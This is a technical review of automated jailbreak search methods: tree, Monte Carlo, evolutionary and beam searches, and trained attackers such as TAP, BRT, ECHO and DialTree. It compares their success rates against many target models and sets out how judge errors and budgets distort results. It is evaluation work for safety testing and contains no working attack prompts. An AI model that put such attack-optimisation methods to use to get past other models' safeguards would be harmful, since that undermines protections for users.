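A beam search deletes a branch for good. Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from programs that play board games, keeps every branch and decides before each step which one deserves the next query. In red-teaming, a step has four parts:

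1. Starting at the root, the program follows the most promising child at each level until it reaches a node it can expand.
2. The attacker model writes a new candidate from that node.
3. The target model answers and the judge scores the reply.
4. The program adds the score to the record of every node on the path back to the root.

The fourth part makes a node's value the average score of everything tried beneath it. TAP instead keeps or prunes a candidate based only on its latest score.

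To choose between children, the program often uses a rule called UCB1:

priority = average score + C × √( ln N / n )

Here n is the number of visits to the child, N is the number of visits to its parent, and C is a constant that the tester sets. The second term is large for a child with few visits, so the search occasionally returns to rarely visited branches. A larger C makes it return more often.

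In the maths tutor example, the tutor should not accept 17 × 6 = 112. The scores now run from 0 to 1, C is 1, and the search has made 12 visits.

| Branch | Visits | Average score | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket bill | 8 | 0.5 | 1.06 |
| Pupil's answer | 3 | 0.4 | 1.31 |
| List of sums to mark | 1 | 0.2 | 1.78 |

The search sends its next query to the list of sums, even though that branch has the lowest score, because a single attempt is weak evidence. A beam search of width two would have deleted the branch after its first reply. If the next two attempts on that branch also score 0.2, the search turns to the pupil's answer. With C at 0.1, the search would have stayed with the ticket bill.

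A search that can return to weak branches is less likely to be misled by an early score, but each return takes a query that beam search would have used on a strong branch. It also has to wait for each score before choosing its next step, so it is harder to run in parallel.

#### BRT's results

Chen and colleagues built a system called BRT (Better Red Teaming) around this search. The branches are instructions about style, such as asking for a concise or a fragmented prompt, and a language model writes a test prompt that follows them. Chen and colleagues first fine-tuned that model, Mistral-7B, to maximise:

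I(Y; A | X) + α × B(Y)

The first term is the mutual information between the instruction A and the output Y for a given request X, which measures how much the output depends on the instruction. B(Y), weighted by α, rewards variety. Without this training, different branches might produce nearly the same prompt, so choosing between them would make little difference.

Averaged over ten target models, BRT succeeded on 55% of goals, compared with 43% for TAP. Nearly all the gain came from four older open models.

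| Target models | BRT's lead over TAP |
|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B and 13B | 22.5 and 21.4 points |
| Llama-2-7B and 13B | 25.5 and 24.1 points |
| Six others, average | 3 points |

On GPT-4 Turbo, which Chen and colleagues single out as evidence of state-of-the-art performance, BRT scored 45.1% and TAP 45.6%.

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of BRT one at a time, with Vicuna-7B as the target model.

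| Version | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Full BRT | 90.0% | 14.1 |
| Without fine-tuning | 51.8% | 25.4 |
| Without the reward | 10.0% | 45.4 |
| Without Monte Carlo tree search | 0.0% | not given |
| TAP | 67.5% | 16.8 |

Plain, unmodified requests succeeded on 20% of goals against the same model, so the version whose success rate fell to zero had probably stopped working altogether. Its result can't show what a simpler search would have achieved, though they take it as proof that the tree search is essential.

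Without fine-tuning, BRT kept its tree search but did worse than TAP and used more queries. This doesn't prove that TAP's search is better, because the attacker models differ, but BRT's lead did depend on its trained prompt writer. BRT's ability to return to neglected branches can't have mattered much on Vicuna-7B, because a search can make few return visits in 14 queries spread over several branches.

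#### Other Monte Carlo methods

Cyber Science Lab's *RedHit* combines Monte Carlo tree search with written reasoning and preference optimisation, which trains the attacker model on pairs of better and worse outputs. Like BRT, it changes both the attacker model and the search, so it would be unclear which change caused a higher success rate.

Other teams, including Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) in *MUSE*, have applied the search to conversations. *DAMON* (2025) reports higher success than existing methods on five models and three benchmarks. The search suits conversations because averaging the scores of everything below a turn can reveal a useful turn that scored badly itself. Jao and Lampinen's Value Probes predict those later scores instead of sampling them.

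### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a population of prompts and makes new ones by mutation and crossover. Mutation changes a single prompt, much as an attacker model refines a node in TAP. Crossover combines parts of two prompts. Tree search can't do this because each node has one parent. If one request to the recipe assistant mentions a family recipe card and another mentions a missing kitchen scale, crossover can produce a request that mentions both. The quality-diversity methods that keep the best prompt in each category are a type of evolutionary search.

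The success rate of AutoDAN, a 2023 genetic algorithm separate from AutoDAN-Turbo, varies widely by target model. Chen and colleagues found that it succeeded on 89% of goals against Vicuna-7B, more than TAP, but on none against either Llama 2 model. Wu and colleagues found success rates of 52% on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.6% on Llama-3.1-8B. AutoDAN was also the slowest method they timed, at 357 seconds per goal.

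Like GCG, AutoDAN ranks prompts by how likely the target model is to begin its response with an agreeing phrase. Its failures may therefore come from this score rather than from its search method, which uses mutation and crossover. To separate the two effects, experiments would need to vary the score and the search method one at a time.

### Changing only the search, or only the score

Wu and colleagues ran both tests with ECHO on 100 goals, using Llama-2-7B as the target model. In the first test, they used HarmSig, their small judge, throughout and compared three search procedures that made the same kinds of edits. Each ran for 20 steps, with 50 replies from the target model per step.

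Greedy search makes all 50 candidates from the best prompt found so far. Simulated annealing also makes 50 candidates from one prompt, but chooses the next prompt partly at random, so it sometimes moves to a worse one. Beam search makes five candidates from each of ten prompts.

| Procedure | Parents per step | Children of each | Success rate | Mean harm score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 1 | 50 | 5% | 0.161 |
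| Greedy search | 1 | 50 | 21% | 0.376 |
| Beam search | 10 | 5 | 48% | 0.626 |

This is strong evidence for keeping several parents. With 100 goals, the 95% range for the gap between beam and greedy search is roughly 14 to 40 percentage points. Query counts can't explain the gap, because beam search would have sent slightly fewer queries if it started from a single prompt, as ECHO's algorithm does.

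The result also fits the earlier calculation about siblings. At a correlation of 0.5, fifty children of one parent count as about two independent candidates, while five children from each of ten unrelated parents count as about 17. ECHO's parents all descend from one request, so the real difference is smaller, but it still favors using several parents. Greedy search can also get stuck, because if none of the 50 edits beats the current best prompt, the next step edits that prompt again.

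The poor result for simulated annealing may have more to do with its settings. The chance of moving to a candidate is proportional to exp(Δs/T), where Δs is the change in score and T is a temperature that falls during the search. Suppose one candidate scores 0.3 higher than the other 49, which are all equal. With T = 0.5, the search picks the best candidate only 3.6% of the time, compared with 2% for a random draw. With T = 0.05, it picks that candidate 89% of the time. If T stays high for most of a 20-step search, the search has few steps left in which to improve.

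Full ECHO adds a check that keeps the goal's main words, tuned probabilities for the edits, and a memory of the best prompts. It reached 59%, 11 points more than the plain beam. With 100 goals, that gain could be due to chance, although the mean harm score also rose from 0.626 to 0.793.

In the second test, Wu and colleagues kept ECHO's whole search and replaced the score.

| Score used in the search | Success rate |
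|---|---|
| Random number | 1% |
| Share of the goal's main words that appear in the reply | 2% |
| Probability of an agreeing phrase | 8% |
| HarmSig | 59% |

Changing the score therefore mattered at least as much as changing the search procedure. The agreeing-phrase score did badly even in a beam search, so it is a likely reason for AutoDAN's failures on the Llama models and for some of GCG's.

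The 1% for random scores in ECHO combines the harm from random pruning with the harm from random reporting, because the same score picks both the survivors and the prompts to report. With random scores, the search could find a successful prompt and then not report it. This could explain why the result differs from that of Jao and Lampinen, whose conversation search did well with random survivors. In their study, a judge read every reply afterwards and reported the highest score.

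ECHO makes small edits, so it depends more on progress accumulated over many steps than TAP does, whose attacker model can rewrite the whole prompt in one step. The gap between beam and greedy search could therefore be smaller in a method like TAP.

### Trained attackers

All these strategies start from scratch on each goal. A trained attacker learns from many other goals before the test, so it needs fewer queries during the test. The DialTree paper compares its trained attacker with several other methods on 200 goals and 12 target models.

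The comparison included Jailbreak-R1, another attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which sends single prompts. It also included X-Teaming, in which several untrained models plan a conversation together. The averages below cover all 12 models, except for the query counts for Jailbreak-R1 and DialTree, which cover ten.

| Method | Form of attack | Average success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
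| Jailbreak-R1 | single prompts | 15% | 4.8 |
| PAIR | single prompts | 18% | about 40 |
| TAP | single prompts | 22% | about 40 |
| X-Teaming | conversation | 37% | not given |
| DialTree before reinforcement learning | conversation | 37% | not given |
| DialTree | conversation | 81% | 2.8 |

DialTree's attacker had an average success rate of 82.7% on six commercial models and 80.2% on six open ones, compared with 18.2% and 26.6% for TAP. TAP used about 14 times as many queries, so a smaller query budget can't explain its lower success rate.

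Training is not the only difference, since DialTree holds a conversation and TAP sends single prompts. Before reinforcement learning, DialTree's attacker had learned only by imitating 397 example conversations, but its average success rate was already higher than TAP's. Results varied widely between target models. On Grok 4, the attacker at this stage succeeded on 7.5% of goals and TAP on 22.5%. On Claude Sonnet 4, the rates were 1.5% and 4%. Reinforcement learning raised DialTree's rates on these two models to 75% and 71%.

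Training an attacker model doesn't guarantee a higher success rate than tree search. Jailbreak-R1, a trained attacker, had a lower average success rate than TAP but used about an eighth as many queries. With 40 queries, it might overtake TAP.

#### Counting the queries used in training

The figure of 2.8 queries excludes those made during training. With five turns, four branches per node and at most 32 surviving nodes, the tree for each training goal can collect at most 340 replies, by coincidence the same maximum as TAP's. Ten passes over 500 goals could therefore collect up to 1.7 million replies.

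Compared with TAP, the trained attacker saves about 37 queries per goal to the model under test, where queries may be expensive or subject to limits. Its training queries went to a one-billion-parameter open model, which a tester can run locally with very little computation per reply. Most testers therefore have little reason to count the two kinds of query equally. If they did, the trained attacker would have to attack some 46,000 goals before it had saved as many queries as training could have used.

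This is possible because the attacker succeeded on models it was not trained against. Its designers did not test whether it would still work after developers trained their models to resist its conversations. A tree search may adapt better to such training because it has no fixed patterns beyond those of its attacker model.

### Which conclusions survive a check of the budgets?

An unequal budget undermines a result only if the winner had the larger one.

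| Comparison | Queries | Higher success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beam, greedy search and annealing in ECHO | equal | beam |
| Conversation beam and Petri | equal in tokens | beam |
| TAP and PAIR | TAP used fewer on six of nine models | TAP |
| BRT and TAP on Vicuna-7B | BRT used slightly fewer | BRT |
| DialTree and TAP | DialTree used far fewer, after training | DialTree |
| Beam of eight and best-of-8 | the beam used at least nine times as many | beam |
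| GCG and TAP on Llama-2-7B | GCG used thousands of times as many | GCG |

The evidence is strongest for following several lines of attack at once. Two comparisons with matched budgets support this approach. Three teams also found that TAP outperforms PAIR, though only TAP's designers found a large difference.

Beam search has not shown an advantage over best-of-N sampling. The only direct comparison gave beam search many more calls, and with similar numbers of calls, best-of-N did better on two of three models. On Fable 5.1, a recent Anthropic model, Franco's tree search did only about one percentage point better than a single rewording without feedback. A tester who adopts tree search because it beat PAIR in 2023 may therefore be accepting longer waits and complexity that a large batch of independent attempts would avoid.

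BRT does outperform TAP on some older models, but the two also use different prompt writers, so its lead can't be credited to Monte Carlo search. A fair test would run beam search and Monte Carlo search with the same trained prompt writer and query limit. DialTree's lead over TAP is too large for the test budget to explain, but it combines the effects of training and conversation. GCG's result on Llama-2-7B is evidence that the model had weaknesses TAP missed, regardless of the effort needed to find them.

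## What does a success rate from such a search say about the model tested?

TAP's success rate on GPT-4o was 94% in tests by Mehrotra and colleagues but 20% in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*. The tests nominally used the same method and model but differed in several ways.

| | Mehrotra and colleagues | DialTree paper |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 50, from AdvBench | 200, from HarmBench |
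| TAP's settings | b = 4, w = 10, d = 10 | not stated |
| Average queries per goal | 16.2 | about 40, across target models |
| Version of GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | not stated |
| Target model's temperature | 0 where possible | 1.0 |
| Judge that guided the search | GPT-4 | not stated |
| Judge that counted successes | GPT-4, score of 10 out of 10 | GPT-4o, score of 5 out of 5 |
| TAP's success rate | 94% | 20% |
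| PAIR's success rate | 78% | 18% |

Chance can't explain a gap of 74 points (95% range roughly 65 to 83). Reply length can't explain it either, since both teams capped replies at 150 tokens.

PAIR's success rate fell almost as far as TAP's, so the main cause is probably something that affected both methods, such as harder goals, a stricter judge or a different version of GPT-4o. A lenient judge in the first study probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because Mehrotra and colleagues also read the responses themselves and counted successes on 88% of goals. The published details aren't enough to determine how much each possible cause contributed. If both teams had saved GPT-4o's responses, they could rescore them with each other's judges to see how much the judges differ, without querying GPT-4o again.

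Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. To define that probability, a tester has to specify what counts as success, which population the goals come from, what resources and information the attacker has, and how several attempts combine into one result per goal. If two tests differ on any of these, their rates estimate different things, and adding more goals to each test won't make the rates comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

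In a tree search, the attacker's resources include the branching factor, beam width, depth and query budget. The 94% success rate therefore depends on both GPT-4o and this particular search, and neither study measured how easily GPT-4o fails in general.

### How a search multiplies a judge's mistakes

A judge that is almost always right about single responses can still report a false success in most searches. Suppose a model acting as a maths tutor never accepts a false sum, but the judge wrongly marks 1% of its replies as successful attacks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 replies is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The table gives this chance for other error rates and numbers of replies.

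| False positives per reply | 10 replies | 40 replies | 100 replies | 340 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 10% | 29% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 63% | 97% |
| 5% | 40% | 87% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Early stopping makes these errors hard to notice. Every success the search reports on this tutor is a mistake, but a tester who checked a random sample of all the judge's verdicts would find the judge 99% accurate.

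In practice, a judge's errors are not independent. A judge that correctly rejects one flat refusal will probably reject the next hundred, so a target model that always refuses in the same words should produce fewer false successes than the table suggests. But top-w pruning increases false successes, because it tends to keep whatever kinds of reply the judge overrates.

Repeated judging can cause the same problem without any search. Mehrotra and colleagues tested whether prompts that worked on one model also worked on another. Because GPT-4's verdicts varied, they asked it to judge each case ten times and counted a success if any verdict was positive. If each verdict had an independent 1% chance of being a false positive, this rule would wrongly count a failed case as a success almost 10% of the time, while a majority vote would almost never do so.

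#### When a second judge counts the successes

If one judge guides the search and another counts the successes, the first judge's false positives can make the target model look safer than it is. Mehrotra and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with weaker judges inside TAP but still used GPT-4 to count the successes. With GPT-3.5 Turbo guiding the search against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP's success rate fell from 84% to 4%, and its average number of queries fell from 22.5 to 4.4. A simple check for refusal phrases also gave a 4% success rate. Both weaker judges had accepted replies that were not successful attacks, which ended the searches too early.

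The searches averaged only 4.4 queries, so very few can have run all ten rounds, and GPT-3.5 Turbo must have marked nearly every goal as achieved. The same searches would therefore have had a success rate close to 100% when judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 4% when judged by GPT-4. This difference between judges may partly explain TAP's low rates in the DialTree comparison.

Letting the search continue after the second judge rejects a result would avoid this. If two judges each wrongly accept 1% of replies and their errors are independent, 1% of searches of 100 replies would produce a false success, compared with 63% with one judge. Two language models often make the same mistakes, so the real improvement would be smaller.

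A separate judge also matters when the first judge was used to train the attacker model. DialTree trained its attacker with a classifier that wrongly flagged 27% of the harmless requests in one benchmark, so the attacker could have learned to trigger the classifier's mistakes. DialTree counted successes with GPT-4o instead, which makes it less likely that those mistakes inflated the results.

### How often was TAP's judge wrong?

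Mehrotra and colleagues report that GPT-4, as the judge, had a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 0%, but they don't state the denominators. The 13% can't be a false positive rate in the usual sense, the share of genuine negatives wrongly accepted, if it covers every reply in a search. TAP averaged 66 queries per goal against Llama-2-7B, so with independent errors at 13% per reply, almost every search would have ended in a false success, yet GPT-4 reported success on only 4% of goals. The 13% may instead be the share of reported successes that were false, or an error rate in a smaller sample of replies.

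The human check is more informative. Mehrotra and colleagues labelled the responses without knowing which method produced them. The table compares GPT-4's counts with the human counts for six of the nine target models, and gives the average for all nine.

| Target model | TAP, GPT-4's count | TAP, human count | PAIR, GPT-4's count | PAIR, human count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 80% | 56% | 68% |
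| GPT-4 | 90% | 74% | 60% | 60% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 76% | 44% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 88% | 78% | 62% |
| PaLM 2 | 98% | 70% | 86% | 62% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 42% | 24% | 22% |
| Average of nine | 78% | 66% | 58% | 53% |

When humans count the successes instead of GPT-4, TAP still does better than PAIR, but its average lead shrinks from 20 points to 13, and its lead on GPT-4 Turbo shrinks from 40 to 18. The 36-point effect of branching on the success rate against GPT-4 Turbo might also be smaller by human count, but Mehrotra and colleagues published only GPT-4's counts for that test.

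The false negative rate of zero is inconsistent with this table. For PAIR on GPT-4 Turbo, the human readers counted successes on 29 of 50 goals and GPT-4, as judge, counted 22, so GPT-4 must have missed at least seven.

### Judges on the responses that attacks produce

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much larger check of judges, using 6,642 human labels. The researchers attacked four open models with several methods, including PAIR and best-of-N sampling, and compared the verdicts of four widely used judges with the human labels. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

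The researchers only labelled responses that another automated judge had already classified as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that are easy to recognise, so their result doesn't show that judges are useless on ordinary responses. But a search returns the same kind of response they labelled, since it stops when a judge classifies a response as harmful. High accuracy on a general test set is therefore weak evidence that a judge can tell whether a search has succeeded.

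The researchers give three reasons why a judge may do worse in red-teaming than in its original tests. Attacks can produce strangely worded responses, each target model has its own style, and some kinds of harm are harder to recognise than others. They also found that best-of-N sampling, which they ran with up to 10,000 attempts per goal, benefited especially from false positives. With 10,000 attempts, a judge that wrongly flags an average of one safe reply in 10,000, with independent errors, would report a false success on 63% of goals for a model that never fails.

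One recommended correction is to multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that are real. People need to check only the reported successes, but the correction doesn't count successful attacks that the judge missed.

Using a single precision for all target models can also mislead. If TAP's 13% means that 87% of reported successes were real, the corrected rates would be 82% for GPT-4o and 85% for PaLM 2, but the human counts were 88% and 70%. A tester should therefore measure precision separately for each target model and method. Precision will usually fall as a model gets safer, because real successes become rarer while the judge keeps making mistakes.

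#### What agreement between judges can show

Many studies check their judge by measuring how often it agrees with people or with another judge. Cohen's kappa adjusts this agreement for chance. It is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree.

| Study | Comparison | Sample | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialTree paper | GPT-4o and three researchers | 132 replies from 30 conversations | 0.75 |
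| Wu and colleagues | HarmBench classifier and two annotators | 200 replies | 0.87 and 0.79 |
| Young | DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama Guard 3 | 500 conversations | 0.54 |

A good kappa doesn't guarantee good precision, because much of the agreement may come from obvious refusals. In Young's sample, DeepSeek V3.1 alone labeled 74 conversations harmful, and Llama Guard 3 alone labeled 32 harmful. Young concludes that the reported success rates may be slightly too high. This weakens the evidence that six of the ten target models fail on nearly every goal, though Young argues that it strengthens the findings. Llama Guard 3 could, however, be wrong about many of the 74.

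Two accurate judges can also give different scores because they measure different things. Wu and colleagues evaluated ECHO's results with the HarmBench classifier, which labels whether a response carries out the request, and with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how usable the harmful content is.

| Target model | HarmBench success rate | Mean StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.4% | 0.857 |
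| Gemma-3-12B | 81.5% | 0.702 |

The two models look equally vulnerable by the first measure, but Gemma looks clearly safer by the second. Wu and colleagues explain that Gemma often went along with a request but gave few details. The right measure depends on whether the developer wants to prevent any compliance or only useful help.

### One attempt or the best of many

A search can produce more than one success rate from the same judge and queries, depending on which of the collected responses are counted. On Qwen2.5-7B, the HarmBench classifier found a success in ECHO's top response for 71.9% of goals, and in at least one of the 25 responses in its memory for 89.2%. The mean StrongREJECT score was 0.780 for the top response and 0.898 for the best of the 25. But if the classifier wrongly marked 1% of safe responses as successes, and these errors were independent, checking 25 responses would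 produce a false success on 22% of goals for a model that never gave a harmful response. Wu and colleagues' human check covered only the top responses.

Whether a method is scored on its top output or on the best of several can change which method appears better. On Gemma-3-12B, a simple text disguise called FlipAttack succeeded on 65.0% of goals with one output per goal. ECHO succeeded on 52.7% with its top output and 81.5% with the best of 25. Wu and colleagues report both figures for ECHO, so readers can see that only the 52.7% is based on the same number of outputs as FlipAttack's 65.0%.

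Repeated attempts have a similar effect. The DialTree paper notes that X-Teaming's published success rate allows ten attempts per goal. It also reports results for X-Teaming and ActorAttack, another conversation method, with fewer attempts against four target models. The last column is the rate expected after five attempts if every goal were equally hard and the attempts were independent.

| Method | 1 attempt | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | Expected after 5 |
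|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack | 22.6% | 38.5% | 45.1% | 72.2% |
| X-Teaming | 44.9% | 69.6% | 78.9% | 94.9% |

Both methods fall well short of the expected rates because some goals are much harder than others.

The target model's temperature also matters, because two settings can give similar success rates on single attempts but very different rates after many. If 10 of 100 prompts always succeed and the rest never do, the success rate is 10% after one attempt per prompt and still 10% after fifty, whereas if every prompt succeeds 10% of the time, it rises to 99.5% after fifty. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 prompts and found that raising the temperature barely changed the average single-attempt rate until the highest settings, but greatly changed how the chances of success were distributed across prompts.

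### When a search finds nothing

In the DialTree comparison, GCG had no successes on three target models, while DialTree's trained attacker succeeded on many of the same goals, with the same judge scoring both.

| Target model | GCG | TAP | DialTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 4% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0% | 3.5% | 53.5% |

As with TAP on Llama-2-7B, the low rates reflected the limits of the searches, not a lack of weaknesses in the models.

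Statistics can put a limit on the failure rate after a null result, but only under narrow conditions. If N independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the chance of success per attempt is:

1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N

After 340 failed attempts, the upper limit on the chance of success per attempt is 0.9%. If the true chance were 0.9%, at least one of another 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The limit applies only to more prompts drawn in the same way, not to a different attacker model or to a conversation. Candidates in a tree are also related, so 340 of them provide less information than 340 independent ones.

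The same formula applies across goals. If a search fails on all 50 goals in a random sample, the 95% upper limit on its success rate for similar goals is about 6%. This limit applies only to the same search with the same budget.

A null result can also come from a fault in the search. The attacker model may have refused to write prompts, or the relevance filter may have deleted nearly everything. The judge may have stopped the search on a false success, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. A tester can check for such faults by running the search on a copy of the target model with a known weakness. For the maths tutor, this could be an added instruction to accept any false sum that a pupil attributes to a textbook. If the search can't find that weakness, its failure on the original tutor is poor evidence of safety.

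### Peak scores and ordinary use

A developer may also want to know how often a model fails for its users. That frequency depends on what users ask as well as on how the model responds:

frequency of failure = Σ P(x) × F(x), summed over all prompts x

The model's failure rate in ordinary use is the sum of P(x)F(x) over all prompts, where P(x) is the share of users' prompts that are x and F(x) is the chance that the model fails on x. A search looks for any prompt with a high F(x), however rarely users send it, so the highest score it finds gives almost no information about that rate.

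Success rates from a search can even rank two models in the opposite order from their failure rates in ordinary use. Suppose one maths tutor accepts a false sum only when the prompt contains a particular odd phrase, and then always does. The phrase and a false sum appear together in one prompt in a million. A second tutor accepts 2% of false sums however the user words them, and one prompt in ten contains a false sum. A search that finds the odd phrase will succeed every time on the first tutor, while 100 independent attempts to get the second to accept a false sum have an 87% chance of at least one success. But in ordinary use the second tutor fails once in 500 prompts, 2,000 times as often as the first.

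To estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use, a tester needs a random sample of real prompts, or of prompts that closely resemble them. The search result is more relevant to deliberate misuse, because someone who wants the model to fail can look for an unusual phrase that causes a failure and share it with others.

Search also exaggerates how reliably a particular prompt works, because it may have selected the winning prompt for an unusual reply or an unusually high score. Running the prompt another 20 times and counting only the new replies gives a fairer estimate. If it succeeds in 2 of those runs, the weakness is real but appears only occasionally.

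### What a report should state

Testers can manage most of the problems above by publishing enough detail. The list below is based on the cases in this section and the cost of each search.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number and source of the goals | Different goals may account for part of TAP's drop from 94% to 20% |
| Target model's version, system prompt and temperature | Commercial models change, and temperature affects repeated attempts |
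| b, w, d and the number of opening prompts | Two searches called TAP can have very different budgets |
| Calls to the target model, attacker model and judge | In a full TAP search, three quarters of the calls don't go to the target model |
| Stopping rule | Stopping at the first reported success can end the search on a judge's mistake |
| Judge that guides the search, judge that counts successes, and their thresholds | Changing TAP's guiding judge moved its success rate from 84% to 4% |
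| Human check of reported successes | It gives the judge's precision on the responses that matter |
| Number of outputs or attempts counted per goal | ECHO's rate on Qwen2.5-7B is 71.9% or 89.2% |
| Success rate at several budgets | Readers can compare searches at equal numbers of queries |
| Repeated runs and intervals | One run may be unusually good or bad |

A tester can calculate success rates at several query budgets without running more queries if the program records how many queries each goal had used when it first succeeded. For example, one search with a maximum of 340 queries also gives the share of goals solved within 10, 40 or 100. The total must include the goals that failed.

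A confidence interval for a success rate should account for both the choice of goals and the randomness in the attacker model, the target model and the judge. A standard formula handles the choice of goals, but only repeated runs can measure the randomness. For DialTree's 75% success rate on Grok 4 over 200 goals, the formula gives a range of about 69% to 81%. But DialTree's average over five training runs was 90%, so the interval from a single run was far too narrow. Tree searches with a fixed attacker model avoid the randomness of training, but their results still vary with the prompts the attacker happens to write.

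For the maths tutor, a short statement with invented results might read as follows:

"We ran TAP with b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10 on 200 false sums, starting from one root and stopping at the first reply that both judges accepted. The tutor accepted 9% of the sums within 40 queries, 15% within 100 and 19% (95% interval 14% to 25%) within 340. Two further runs gave 17% and 22% at 340 queries. A teacher read the 38 successful replies from the first run and confirmed 35."
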